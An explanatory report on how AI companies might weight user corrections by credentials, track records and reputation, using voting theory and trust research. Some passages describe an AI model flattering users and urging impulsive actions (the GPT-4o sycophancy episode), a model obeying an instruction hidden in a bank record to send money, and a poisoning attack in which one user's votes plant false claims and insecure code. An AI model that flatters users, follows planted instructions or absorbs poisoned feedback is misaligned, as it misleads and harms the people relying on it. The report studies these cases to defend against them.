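# Weighting User Corrections by Expertise, Reputation and Track Record

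## User corrections and the reasons to weight them

A user correction is a user's statement that an AI model's output is wrong, usually with a replacement for the wrong part. People who use chatbots and coding assistants make such statements all the time, mostly unprompted, and the companies that run these systems can collect them to improve the model for everyone. Many corrections are themselves wrong, however, and the company often has no independent answer to hold them against. One response is to let some users' corrections count for more than others'. The number that sets how much one user's correction counts is its weight. (Engineers also call a model's internal parameters its weights; the two senses are unrelated.)

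### The path of one correction

Suppose a medical assistant built on a large language model, like ChatGPT, tells a user that the usual dose of a drug is 50 milligrams, and the user replies that the correct dose is 5 milligrams. The assistant may accept the correction, perhaps because the user claims to be a pharmacist, or it may stand by its answer. Either way, only this user is affected so far.

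For the correction to go further, the company has to notice it. Some products ask users for feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022, with a thumbs-down button that opened a menu of reasons, among them "Nonsensical / Incorrect". The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which drew out a correction in the user's own words. Other corrections arrive as ordinary replies, which are hard for the company to find in its logs. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn in about a hundred conversations by hand, then prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, to pick out the turns that contained feedback. It found about 36% of them, and 61% of the turns it flagged were feedback.

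The company then stores the correction, usually with the conversation around it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may add the entire conversation to the training data, even if the user has opted out of training.

The company next has to decide whether to accept the correction, which depends on whether it applies to other users and whether it is true. Many corrections fail the first test. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to classify critical feedback from real conversations and found that only 47.9% of it should apply to every user who asks the same question. As an example of feedback that should not, they describe a person who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. A human annotator checked 165 of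 the model's classifications and agreed with 86.1% of them.

Checking whether a correction is true takes more work. A pharmacist on the company's staff could look up the dose, which would produce a verified answer, meaning one that somebody establishes independently of the users whose reliability is in question, by a test, a measurement, a later outcome or a separate review. But nobody can review every correction this way, and using another model as the reviewer has had mixed results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, let models repair them with and without feedback, and kept the cases where only the repair that used feedback had worked. A strong judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then chose between the two versions. It preferred the one that had fixed the error only 54.6% of the time when the repairs came from the larger of two models, and 80.9% of the time when they came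 from the smaller. It did worse on real conversations (34% and 54%), although those figures are less certain because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check of what counted as fixed. Where neither a reviewer nor a judge model can settle whether a correction is true, a weight serves as a substitute for verification.

If the correction is accepted, it can enter a shared update, meaning a change to a model or its memory that affects all users. One way to make this update is retraining, in which engineers turn accepted corrections into training examples or a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) and adjust the model's parameters. The BlenderBot team planned to do this in large successive batches. The cycle can now be much faster. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it collects billions of tokens of user interactions, distills them into reward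 signals and produces a new version of its model every five hours. Engineers can weight a correction in this process by multiplying its contribution to training by the weight.

The other route is for the company to write "usual dose: 5 mg" into the assistant's memory, a store of text it consults before it answers anyone, and leave the parameters unchanged. The company can then use a weight to decide whether to admit the correction. A false entry in memory is also easier to undo, since someone can delete it. Retraining blends a correction with thousands of others, so undoing it often means going back to an earlier version of the whole model.

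### Two distinctions

Unlike a preference rating, a correction such as "The dose is 5 milligrams" is either true or false, so a company can later count how often a given user's corrections were right. A rating only expresses a reaction. A thumbs-down on an answer about a drug dose might mean that the dose is wrong, that the answer is too long, or that the user did not want to hear about side effects.

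A correction carries more information than a vote, but it does not always make better training material. Shuster and colleagues compared the two in experiments with paid crowdworkers. Human evaluators rated 33.2% of an older chatbot's responses as good. Training on people's suggested replacements raised this to 40.3%, while the best method that used only votes raised it to 37.8%. Votes worked better with a stronger starting model, raising its share of good responses from 49.3% to 55.5%, compared with 52.2% for replacements.

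The second distinction is between a shared update and a change for one user. BlenderBot 3 kept a long-term memory of facts useful only to that user, such as having a black cat. ChatGPT controls memory separately from training, and OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* calls the training setting "Improve the model for everyone". A patient whose doctor has prescribed an unusually low dose may be right to correct the assistant, and the assistant should remember the correction for that patient. In shared memory, the same correction would be wrong for most other patients. Weights matter for shared updates because one person's correction changes what other people read.

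### Why equal treatment fails

The simplest policy gives every correction the same weight and adopts whatever most users support. If three people misremember a dose as 50 and one pharmacist says 5, the assistant keeps saying 50. The text of a correction gives little indication of whether to trust it, because a pharmacist, a confused patient and a prankster can all type the same sentence.

Ignoring users altogether would avoid this problem but would also discard useful feedback. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models the feedback from real conversations, the share of complaints that the revised answers resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. These figures measure whether the revisions dealt with the complaints, not whether the complaints were right. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training that drew on the content of user feedback helped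 on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that prompts which led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were thanking the model for not refusing an improper request.

Ordinary user approval contributed to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to please the user).

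Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, though, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users, who outnumbered these experienced testers, and launched. It began the rollout on 24 April, started to withdraw the update four days later, and has since called the launch the wrong decision. The case for listening to the testers is easier to make in hindsight, since their unease was vague and sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing. Weighting users by how much they agreed with one another would not have helped, because it would have favoured the same enthusiastic majority.

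Unlike GPT-4o's users, who meant no harm, the user studied in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) is malicious. The paper showed in simulation that one person with an ordinary account could use prompts and votes alone to plant false claims in a model that everyone shares. The experiments mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, with cross-checks on Qwen 2.5-7B; both are small open models. In the main experiments, the attacker's votes made up a tenth of 2,000 training examples. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model's choice of the false answer rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For fake financial news it rose from 34% to 80.7%, and when asked to write code, the model produced an insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

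Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of false votes and much less on their share. With a hundred ordinary examples for every malicious one, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Companies have tended to assume that one bad actor has little effect among many honest users, and this result contradicts that. Giving unknown accounts a low weight would at least reduce the effect of each false vote they cast.

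The result has limits that affect how worried a company should be. Most of the large effects come from multiple-choice tests, which is not how people use an assistant. In open-ended answers about the invented animal and the fake news, the model mostly answered from what it had learned before. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. The paper calls the effects comparable under direct preference optimisation, a second common training method, but its figures are much lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. The study could not test whatever safeguards commercial services have.

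### Four grounds for trust

A company that gives user corrections unequal weights needs grounds for setting those weights. A credential is a qualification or role that an institution attests, such as a pharmacist's licence. A track record is how often a user's past corrections matched verified answers. A company can build one by asking users check questions, for which it already has verified answers. Reputation is a score based on other users' votes or on how often the user agrees with other users. Domain-specific trust is a separate estimate of a user's reliability for each subject, so a pharmacist's excellent record on doses adds no weight to their corrections about tax law.

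These grounds are evidence of rather different things, which an older theory of trust helps to distinguish. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust inside organisations, argued that three qualities explain most of what makes a person trustworthy. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the person seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is the perception that the person keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Each can vary independently of the others, so a brilliant pharmacist may still bear the company a grudge.

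Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) applied this scheme to AI assistants in *TRUSTMI*, with the assistant as the trusting party and the user as the trusted one. They built 2,000 conversations in which the assistant could either act on a claim it could not verify or complete the same request without relying on that claim. By adjusting the internal activations of six models, they could make the models rely more or less on users' claims. In one example, a model with trust turned up followed an instruction hidden in a bank record and sent money to a stranger. With trust turned down, it ignored the instruction and finished the user's task.

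In Mayer and colleagues' account, the one who trusts also takes the risk. But when a company accepts a user's correction to a dose in a shared update, the risk falls mostly on other patients, who had no part in the decision. The user's benevolence towards those patients is therefore what matters.

None of the four grounds gives a company good evidence of benevolence, the quality that the attacker in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues lacked. A licence is decent evidence of the holder's ability when it was granted, and some evidence of integrity if the profession can expel members who break its rules. It is little evidence of what the holder wants from this particular assistant. A track record measures ability most directly but is only weak evidence of integrity, since a person can be accurate for months and then lie when lying benefits them. Mayer and colleagues similarly observe that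 someone may be perfectly consistent in serving themselves. Domain-specific trust makes the estimate of ability more precise but adds no evidence about motives. Reputation is the only one of the four that might reflect benevolence, because other users may notice who is helpful and fair. But it records only their impressions, and they may simply be rewarding people who agree with them.

### What the laboratories disclose

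Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all tell users that their feedback may help improve models. In what they publish for users about this, as of August 2026, none of them mentions giving one person's feedback more weight than another's.

Some of the practices AI companies describe would make it difficult to weight corrections by a user's track record. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps feedback for up to five years, but it separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, specially trained teams review feedback, which Google then keeps for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. A track record requires a series of corrections linked to one person, and these practices remove that link. A company could still calculate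 a weight before removing the user's identity and attach only that number to the feedback. It is not publicly known whether any of them does this.

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes how a model behaves, but those weights apply to kinds of evidence, such as correctness or users' approval, and not to individual people. By contrast, Meta's BlenderBot 3 team announced in 2022, after experiments on telling helpful users from trolls, that it would filter its training data with methods that score each user's trustworthiness.

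## Judging the person and judging the claim

A company that weights corrections by who sent them, instead of checking the claims, assumes three things: that many corrections can't be verified when they arrive, that a person's error rate stays fairly steady from one correction to the next, and that the company can afford to measure that rate. If all three are true, the company learns something from the sender's identity that it could not learn from the correction alone.

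*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper about how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, describes a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. The listener understands the proposition but has never assessed it, and has far better reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is nine years old.

Goldman expresses the value of someone's word as a likelihood ratio, the probability that they would make the claim if it were true divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose an assistant's answers about drug doses are wrong one time in ten. One user objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, a ratio of 18. Another objects to half of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones, a ratio of 2. Before anyone objects, the odds that an answer is wrong are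 1 to 9. An objection multiplies those odds by the user's ratio, so the first user's objection raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, and the second user's raises them only to 2 to 9, or 18%.

### When someone can check the claim

The speaker matters much less once a good check is available. Suppose a reviewer looks up the dose, and such lookups flag 99% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, with errors that are independent of the users' errors. If the lookup also finds an error, the probability that the answer is wrong rises to 99.5% after the first user's complaint and to about 96% after the second's. This narrows the gap between the two users from 49 percentage points to about four, and a check that never failed would remove it.

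The objection to scoring people at all is serious because many user corrections can be checked directly. A coding assistant can run a user's replacement against the program's tests, and if the tests are good, a stranger's working fix deserves the same acceptance as a senior engineer's. Giving the engineer extra weight there would make a difference only when the engineer is wrong, and then it would do harm.

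The premise still holds for claims that are hard to check when they arrive. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, only someone with specialist knowledge could assess it, but on the day anyone there will be able to. A company could in principle wait for such claims to become checkable, but other users would go on reading the disputed answer in the meantime.

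### Whether error rates are stable

Another of Goldman's examples is relevant to the premise of a steady error rate. A driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby describing the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road.

Goldman uses the case to show that facts about a speaker can destroy the value of what they say. The case is also a reason not to give each person a single score. The speaker might have perfect eyesight and a flawless record of identifying cars, but neither would help, because this time he could not see them. A person's error rate depends on the subject, their motives, and what they were able to observe, and a company could easily overlook the last of these. A user who reliably spots errors in code they have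 just run may do no better than guessing about code they have only read.

So the premise is safe only when new corrections resemble the ones on which the company measured the user. How similar they must be is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs for a pharmacist correcting doses and a customer reporting whether a refund went through.

### What measurement requires

Most of Goldman's paper concerns the premise that someone who lacks the answers can still measure reliability. His novice cannot judge the experts' claims directly, and a company that has received a correction it cannot verify is in much the same position. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

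- the arguments the experts give, and how well each meets the other's objections;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people who know the field, including credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- track records.

Three of these correspond roughly to grounds for trust that a company could use: credentials, track records and reputation (which corresponds to agreement). Signs of interest or bias bear most directly on a user's benevolence, but none of those grounds covers them. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published studies of new cancer drugs and found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Someone who corrects an assistant's account of a drug's side effects may be accurate on most subjects and still work for the manufacturer.

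Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds no evidence for a claim if that person is just as likely to echo the first when the claim is false as when it is true, even if both people are equally accurate. Ten users who copied a dosage from the same website without checking it therefore provide no more evidence than one of them would.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only an expert could assess in advance often become easy to assess later. A layperson cannot say which repair will fix a broken air conditioner but can see whether it runs afterwards. He adds that many questions have so many possible answers that a correct one is unlikely to be a lucky guess. A user who supplies the right drug dose has therefore given stronger evidence of expertise than one who only points out that the assistant's dose is wrong.

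Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that applying these tests properly takes the very expertise that the novice lacks. He gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but little evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, when a programmer rewrites the assistant's code and the program runs, the company knows that the replacement works, but not yet that the original was broken. A track record that counts every working replacement as a successful correction will therefore overstate the accuracy of people who often rewrite working code.

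Levy also argues that track records are least available where people most need them. If everyone could see who had been right, the dispute would usually be over already. Experts still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, even though deaths are among the easier outcomes to count. On a question like that, a company has no verified answers to score its users against.

Levy's argument is less of a problem for a company than for a lone novice, because the company can employ a pharmacist to establish some answers. Levy accepts that people can use Goldman's tests to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. Check questions do this, since the company trusts its own pharmacist's answers and comes to trust users who keep matching them. If the pharmacist is wrong, the scheme will reward users who share the mistake.

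Estimating anyone's reliability accurately remains difficult. *Goldman on probabilistic inference* (2002) makes this objection to a different result of Goldman's, about a reasoner who estimates the reliability of evidence correctly. A small number of observations gives only a rough estimate. If a user gets eight of ten check questions right, the usual 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 49% to 94%. If they get eighty of a hundred right, it narrows to between 71% and 87%.

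Asking a user a hundred questions is worthwhile when the company can apply the resulting track record to hundreds of later corrections. If the user will send only three corrections in a year, verifying those three would take less work. The measurement premise is therefore most plausible for a fairly small group of frequent contributors. Goldman, who wrote about novices in general, conceded that they only occasionally know the track records of the experts in front of them, and he called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

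### Helpers and trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), part of Meta's work on BlenderBot 3, is an early experimental comparison of judging people with judging what they submit. In its benchmark, SafetyMix, simulated users supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe. A classifier learns from the labels and is then tested on clean data. The experiment is several years old and its classifier, with 128 million parameters, is tiny by current standards, but the filters it compares are simple enough that their behaviour is still instructive.

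Honest users, whom the paper calls helpers, label everything correctly. Ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. Master trolls do the same with messages that are deliberately hard to classify, while lazy trolls label mostly at random. Safe trolls mark everything safe, and unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe. Gaslight trolls submit only offensive messages that are hard to detect, and mark them all safe. In each test with trolls, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of one kind. The classifier had just 200 training messages, about ten from each user.

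Ju and colleagues' filters used no verified answers. To remove suspect examples, they divided the training data into parts and trained a model on all but one. They compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels, repeated this for every part, and threw out the labels that disagreed. To remove suspect users, they counted each user's disagreements with the model and threw out everything from anyone who had too many. A combined filter removed everything from the worst users, then the suspect examples from everyone else.

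They also tried a softer method, which gives each example a score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the same user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over that user's other examples. The filter removes examples that score below a threshold. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the claim and the person. At 1 the score depends only on the example, and at 0 it depends only on the user's other examples. Suppose a user marks a message unsafe and the model gives that label a probability of 0.4. With α at 0.5, the example scores 0.65 if the user's other examples average 0.9, and 0.3 if they average 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the example in the first case and remove it in the second.

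The table gives the classifier's error rate on the clean test after each kind of filtering. The last row gives the rate for a perfect filter, which would remove all the wrong labels and no others.

| Filter | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspect examples | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
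| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Mixed score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods which consider the user work best. Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter, which judges both users and examples, did come closest to the results with perfect knowledge. Adding judgments about users lowered the error rate from 19% with examples alone to 12%. But judging users alone did worse than either, at 23%. An ordinary troll still labels a fifth of messages correctly, and removing the user discards those labels too.

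Even that gain depended on the kind of bad user. Lazy trolls are the benchmark's nearest equivalent to careless but well-meaning people. Against them, removing suspect examples cut the error to 8%, and removing suspect users as well did not lower it further. If most wrong corrections come from careless people, this result is more relevant than the one for ordinary trolls. When nobody was misbehaving, the filters that removed users outright raised the error from 4% to 5% or 6% by throwing out honest work.

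Against gaslight trolls, all three methods that considered the user did worse than no filter at all, with error rates between 28% and 38% compared with 21%. Removing suspect examples also did worse, at 31%. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such disguised messages. This is plausible because the filters measured trust by agreement with a model that had learned partly from the trolls. The paper does not explain why the filter that removed whole users led to the worst error rate of all, even though it caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' false labels and removed no correct ones.

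SafetyMix cannot test whether users' error rates are stable, because each of its simulated trolls misbehaves at a fixed rate. A user's other examples are therefore bound to be informative. The paper's remark that trolls tend to be repeat offenders needs evidence from real people.

Ju and colleagues used messages from BlenderBot 3's public website. Shuster and colleagues had warned that some visitors to the site might not care enough to give useful feedback and that others might be hostile. Crowdworkers judged 31% of visitors' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those poor messages to be rude or inappropriate. For the main comparison, three crowdworkers labelled each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the majority decided whether it was a good response. An existing safety classifier then scored the messages, either one at a time or with a mixed score that also drew on the same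 person's other messages.

The mixed score identified poor messages better across a range of values of α. (The paper gives 0 as the value of α at which the two methods coincide, but by its own formula the value is 1.) Real visitors' bad behaviour was therefore somewhat consistent, at least over the few messages the study could observe. The study measured rudeness and irrelevance, though, so it would not have detected a polite and attentive visitor who was wrong about a drug dose.

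### What the user could see

A newer paper, *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026), returns to the problem of the blindfolded car-spotter. It studied small language models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that worked for simulated users by day and were retrained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated working lives, most of them two weeks long and the longest a full year. Depending on the life, the judge was the true outcome, a summary of the user's verdict, the model's own assessment of its work, or a separate, fixed model that read the user's reaction.

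Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the user knew whether the purchase was right. Models that learned from the true outcome raised their average score on held-out tasks from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Nearly all of what the models learned was how to complete a purchase, so the scores measure a narrow skill.

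Reading users' reactions worked only when the reader could tell politeness from approval. One version mistook disappointed shoppers' polite goodbyes for success, and three of its five lives learned from these on the first night and never recovered. Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. Kongsilp could not establish the cause.

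The experiment then moved to τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. Customers often thanked the agent for a cancellation or payment that it had got wrong. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over thirty days. Some of that decline had other causes, since the same model fell to 13% even when it learned from the true outcome. With three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant.

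Across 97 two-week lives in the shop, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night allows a cleaner comparison because every life began at about the same level. In seven of the twenty lives that relied on a reader of reactions, the model learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less, while none of the other thirteen did.

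Kongsilp advises learning from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and elsewhere combining reactions with evidence that somebody can verify. The supporting experiments used simulated users, very small models and a few lives per condition. They never weighted one user above another, and they dealt mostly with approval, whereas a correction is a complaint. But the reason for the advice also applies to corrections. Even a skilled reading of a user's reaction cannot recover a fact that the user did not have.

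A good track record can't make up for weak evidence for a particular claim. A customer who had been right about a hundred purchases in a shop would have earned a high weight, but their sincere report that an airline agent had cancelled their flight would still count for very little if they had only the agent's word for it. To follow Kongsilp's rule, a company would have to record how each user knew what they were claiming, as well as who they were. The simplest way to find out how they knew is to ask, though users can be mistaken about that too.

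## How much influence a weight should give

Once a company has estimated how often a user is right, it has to turn that estimate into a weight. In the simplest case, research on how committees should vote gives an exact answer.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose a question has two possible answers, 5 mg and 50 mg, and that at the outset each is equally likely to be true. A user picks the true answer with probability p, whichever it is, and users make their errors independently. Goldman's likelihood ratio for a vote for 5 mg is then p/(1 − p). Every vote for 5 mg multiplies the odds on 5 mg by the voter's ratio, and every vote for 50 mg divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

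log odds on 5 mg = (sum of w over users who say 5) − (sum of w over users who say 50), where w = log(p/(1 − p))

If the total is positive, 5 mg is the more probable answer and the company should choose it. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that under these assumptions no other way of combining the votes is right more often.

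With natural logarithms, a user who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a user who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If two 70% users contradict the 90% user, their weights add up to 1.69, so the 90% user's answer wins, with a 62% chance of being right. A third 70% user brings the total to 2.54, and the answer the three share wins, with a 59% chance of being right. A user who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right less often has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

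Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the best members deciding alone, while a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The weights let the two strong members decide when they agree and leave the other three to break the tie when they don't. The exact weights hardly matter here, because every vote would come out the same way whether each strong member held 26% of the total weight or 47%.

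A user's weight depends only on that user's accuracy, but the influence it gives depends on who else votes. In a group of three users with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the third outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the first user's accuracy rises to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, although the third user's weight has not changed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a weighted vote is more accurate than every individual voter unless one voter weighs at least as much as all the others combined.

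### More than two answers

Most corrections have more than two possible answers. When there are K possible answers and a user is right with probability p, the usual assumption is that a user who is wrong is equally likely to give any of the K − 1 wrong answers, so each has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). Dividing p by that probability and taking the logarithm gives a weight of log(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)). *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) arrives at this weight for human labellers, and *Vector Prism* (2025) does so for the answers of vision-language models.

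| Chance of being right | Weight with two answers | Weight with ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.60 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3.04 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.79 |

With ten possible doses, two users who are each right 70% of the time and agree have a combined weight of 6.09, enough to outweigh the user who is right 90% of the time. The 90% user would outweigh them if there were only two possible answers, but not if there were three. People who make independent mistakes rarely choose the same wrong dose when there are several, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

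Real errors favor some wrong answers over others. A misplaced decimal point turns 5 mg into 50 mg much more often than into 35 mg. If half of a 70% user's errors are this tenfold slip, their vote for 50 mg against 5 mg should get a weight of only 1.54, instead of the 3.04 it would get if errors were spread evenly. Ai and colleagues, who combine language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, even out the errors by randomly shuffling the option labels before counting votes. But two voters who choose the same tempting wrong option still end up with the same label after the shuffle, which violates the assumption that voters err independently.

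### The assistant's own answer and the cost of a mistake

An assistant's existing answer is usually right, so the company should also add log(π/(1 − π)) to the total, where π is the probability, before anyone votes, that the correction is right. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten and only one other answer is possible, this term is −2.20. It exactly cancels one vote for the correction from a user who is right 90% of the time, leaving even odds. The company could estimate π from the assistant's overall error rate, or from the model's confidence in the particular answer if that confidence has proved accurate.

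This term changes only the size of the majority a correction needs, not the users' weights. When the term is large enough, the votes may not be worth counting. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *On the significance of the prior of a correct decision in committees* gives conditions under which a committee does better by following the prior probability alone than by taking a simple majority vote.

The required majority also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) include in the threshold in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*. If adopting a wrong dose would do ten times as much harm as leaving one in place, the total must exceed log 10, or 2.30. Adding the 2.20 needed to overcome the assistant's own answer brings the requirement to 4.50, which takes six users at 70% or three at 90%.

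Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also allow each voter two error rates, one for each possible truth. Corrections need this because most people who read an answer say nothing about it. Suppose a user reports 2% of the wrong answers they read and 0.1% of the right ones. A complaint from this user has a weight of 3.00 and their silence has a weight of −0.02, so the silence of about 156 such readers would cancel one complaint. A company that counts complaints without counting readers will therefore be too quick to change its most-read answers.

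### When users copy one another

The calculation goes badly wrong if the three 70% users who said 50 mg all copied it from one web page. The second and third votes then add no evidence, as Goldman showed for experts who echo one another. If we count the three votes separately, they outweigh the 90% user's vote, and that user's answer appears to have a 41% chance of being right. Counting them as one vote, with a weight of 0.85, raises that chance to 79%.

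Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members may influence one another but do not influence other blocs. A company would estimate how often each bloc as a whole is right and give the bloc a single log-odds weight. Shapley and Grofman expect this to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated. To find the blocs, the company could look for corrections with identical wording or links, or ask people where they got their information.

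Dependence is often only partial. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study it in groups of language models, but their mathematics would apply equally to people. In their model, whether a voter errs depends partly on a factor that all the voters share, such as how misleading the question is, and partly on chance that affects only that voter. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the variation comes from the shared factor. If every voter is right with probability α, then as the group grows, even the best voting rule has an error rate that approaches

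Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

and never falls below it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 70% of the time, this floor is 12% when ρ is 0.2 and 23% when ρ is 0.5. Another ten thousand users would not lower it.

Lundberg (2017) notes that a large group can still approach certainty if the average correlation between its members falls to zero as the group grows. That seems unlikely among users who read the same websites.

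Under some kinds of dependence, agreement is evidence against an answer. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has deceived or bribed that voter. Nobody knows which voter it is, but if all three agree, they must all be wrong.

### When p is only an estimate

A company never knows p exactly. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies the case in which the company knows only that a user got k out of m test questions right. If the company puts k/m straight into the log-odds formula, a user who gets five out of five right has an estimated p of 100% and an infinite weight, so one lucky newcomer would outvote everyone else.

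They show that a company can avoid this by first assuming how accuracy varies among users. The best weight is then log((α + k)/(β + m − k)), where α and β (unrelated to the α above) act like the user's right and wrong answers from before the test. With both set to 1, five out of five gives a weight of 1.79. Eight out of ten gives 1.10 and eighty out of a hundred gives 1.35, which is close to the correct weight of 1.39 for a user known to be right 80% of the time.

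Berend and Kontorovich also tried a cruder weight for short records, k/m − ½. In simulations with five voters whose accuracies ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, the unadjusted log-odds weight overtook the crude one only after about 60 test answers per voter. The weight that used α and β beat both at every record length, but the simulation favored it because its assumption about how accuracy varies was exactly true there. When they chose the voters' accuracies to put the crude weight at the greatest disadvantage, the unadjusted log-odds weight overtook it after only about 13 answers per voter.

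### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists face the same problem when they combine forecasts. They have formulas for the best weights, but a simple average often does as well or better in practice. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this repeated finding in 2004.

When a simple average beats a weighted one, the usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights cancel out the benefit of weighting. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises an analysis by Smith and Wallis, who showed that if the best weights are nearly equal, a simple average can beat weights estimated from data, because the estimates can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, adds that the possible gain from weighting is often too small to make up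 for the estimation error.

The same thing can happen with corrections. Take three users who are right 70%, 75% and 80% of the time. None of them outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is a simple majority, which is right 84.5% of the time. The company does not know these rates, so it gives each user ten check questions. They get six, seven and nine right, which are ordinary scores for users this accurate. With α and β both set to 1, their weights are 0.34, 0.69 and 1.61. The third user then decides every disagreement alone, and the group's accuracy falls to 80%.

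The company can fix this with a better starting assumption. If it knows that its typical user is right about 70% of the time, it can set α to 7 and β to 3. The weights become 0.62, 0.85 and 1.39, so the first two users can again outvote the third, and accuracy returns to 84.5%.

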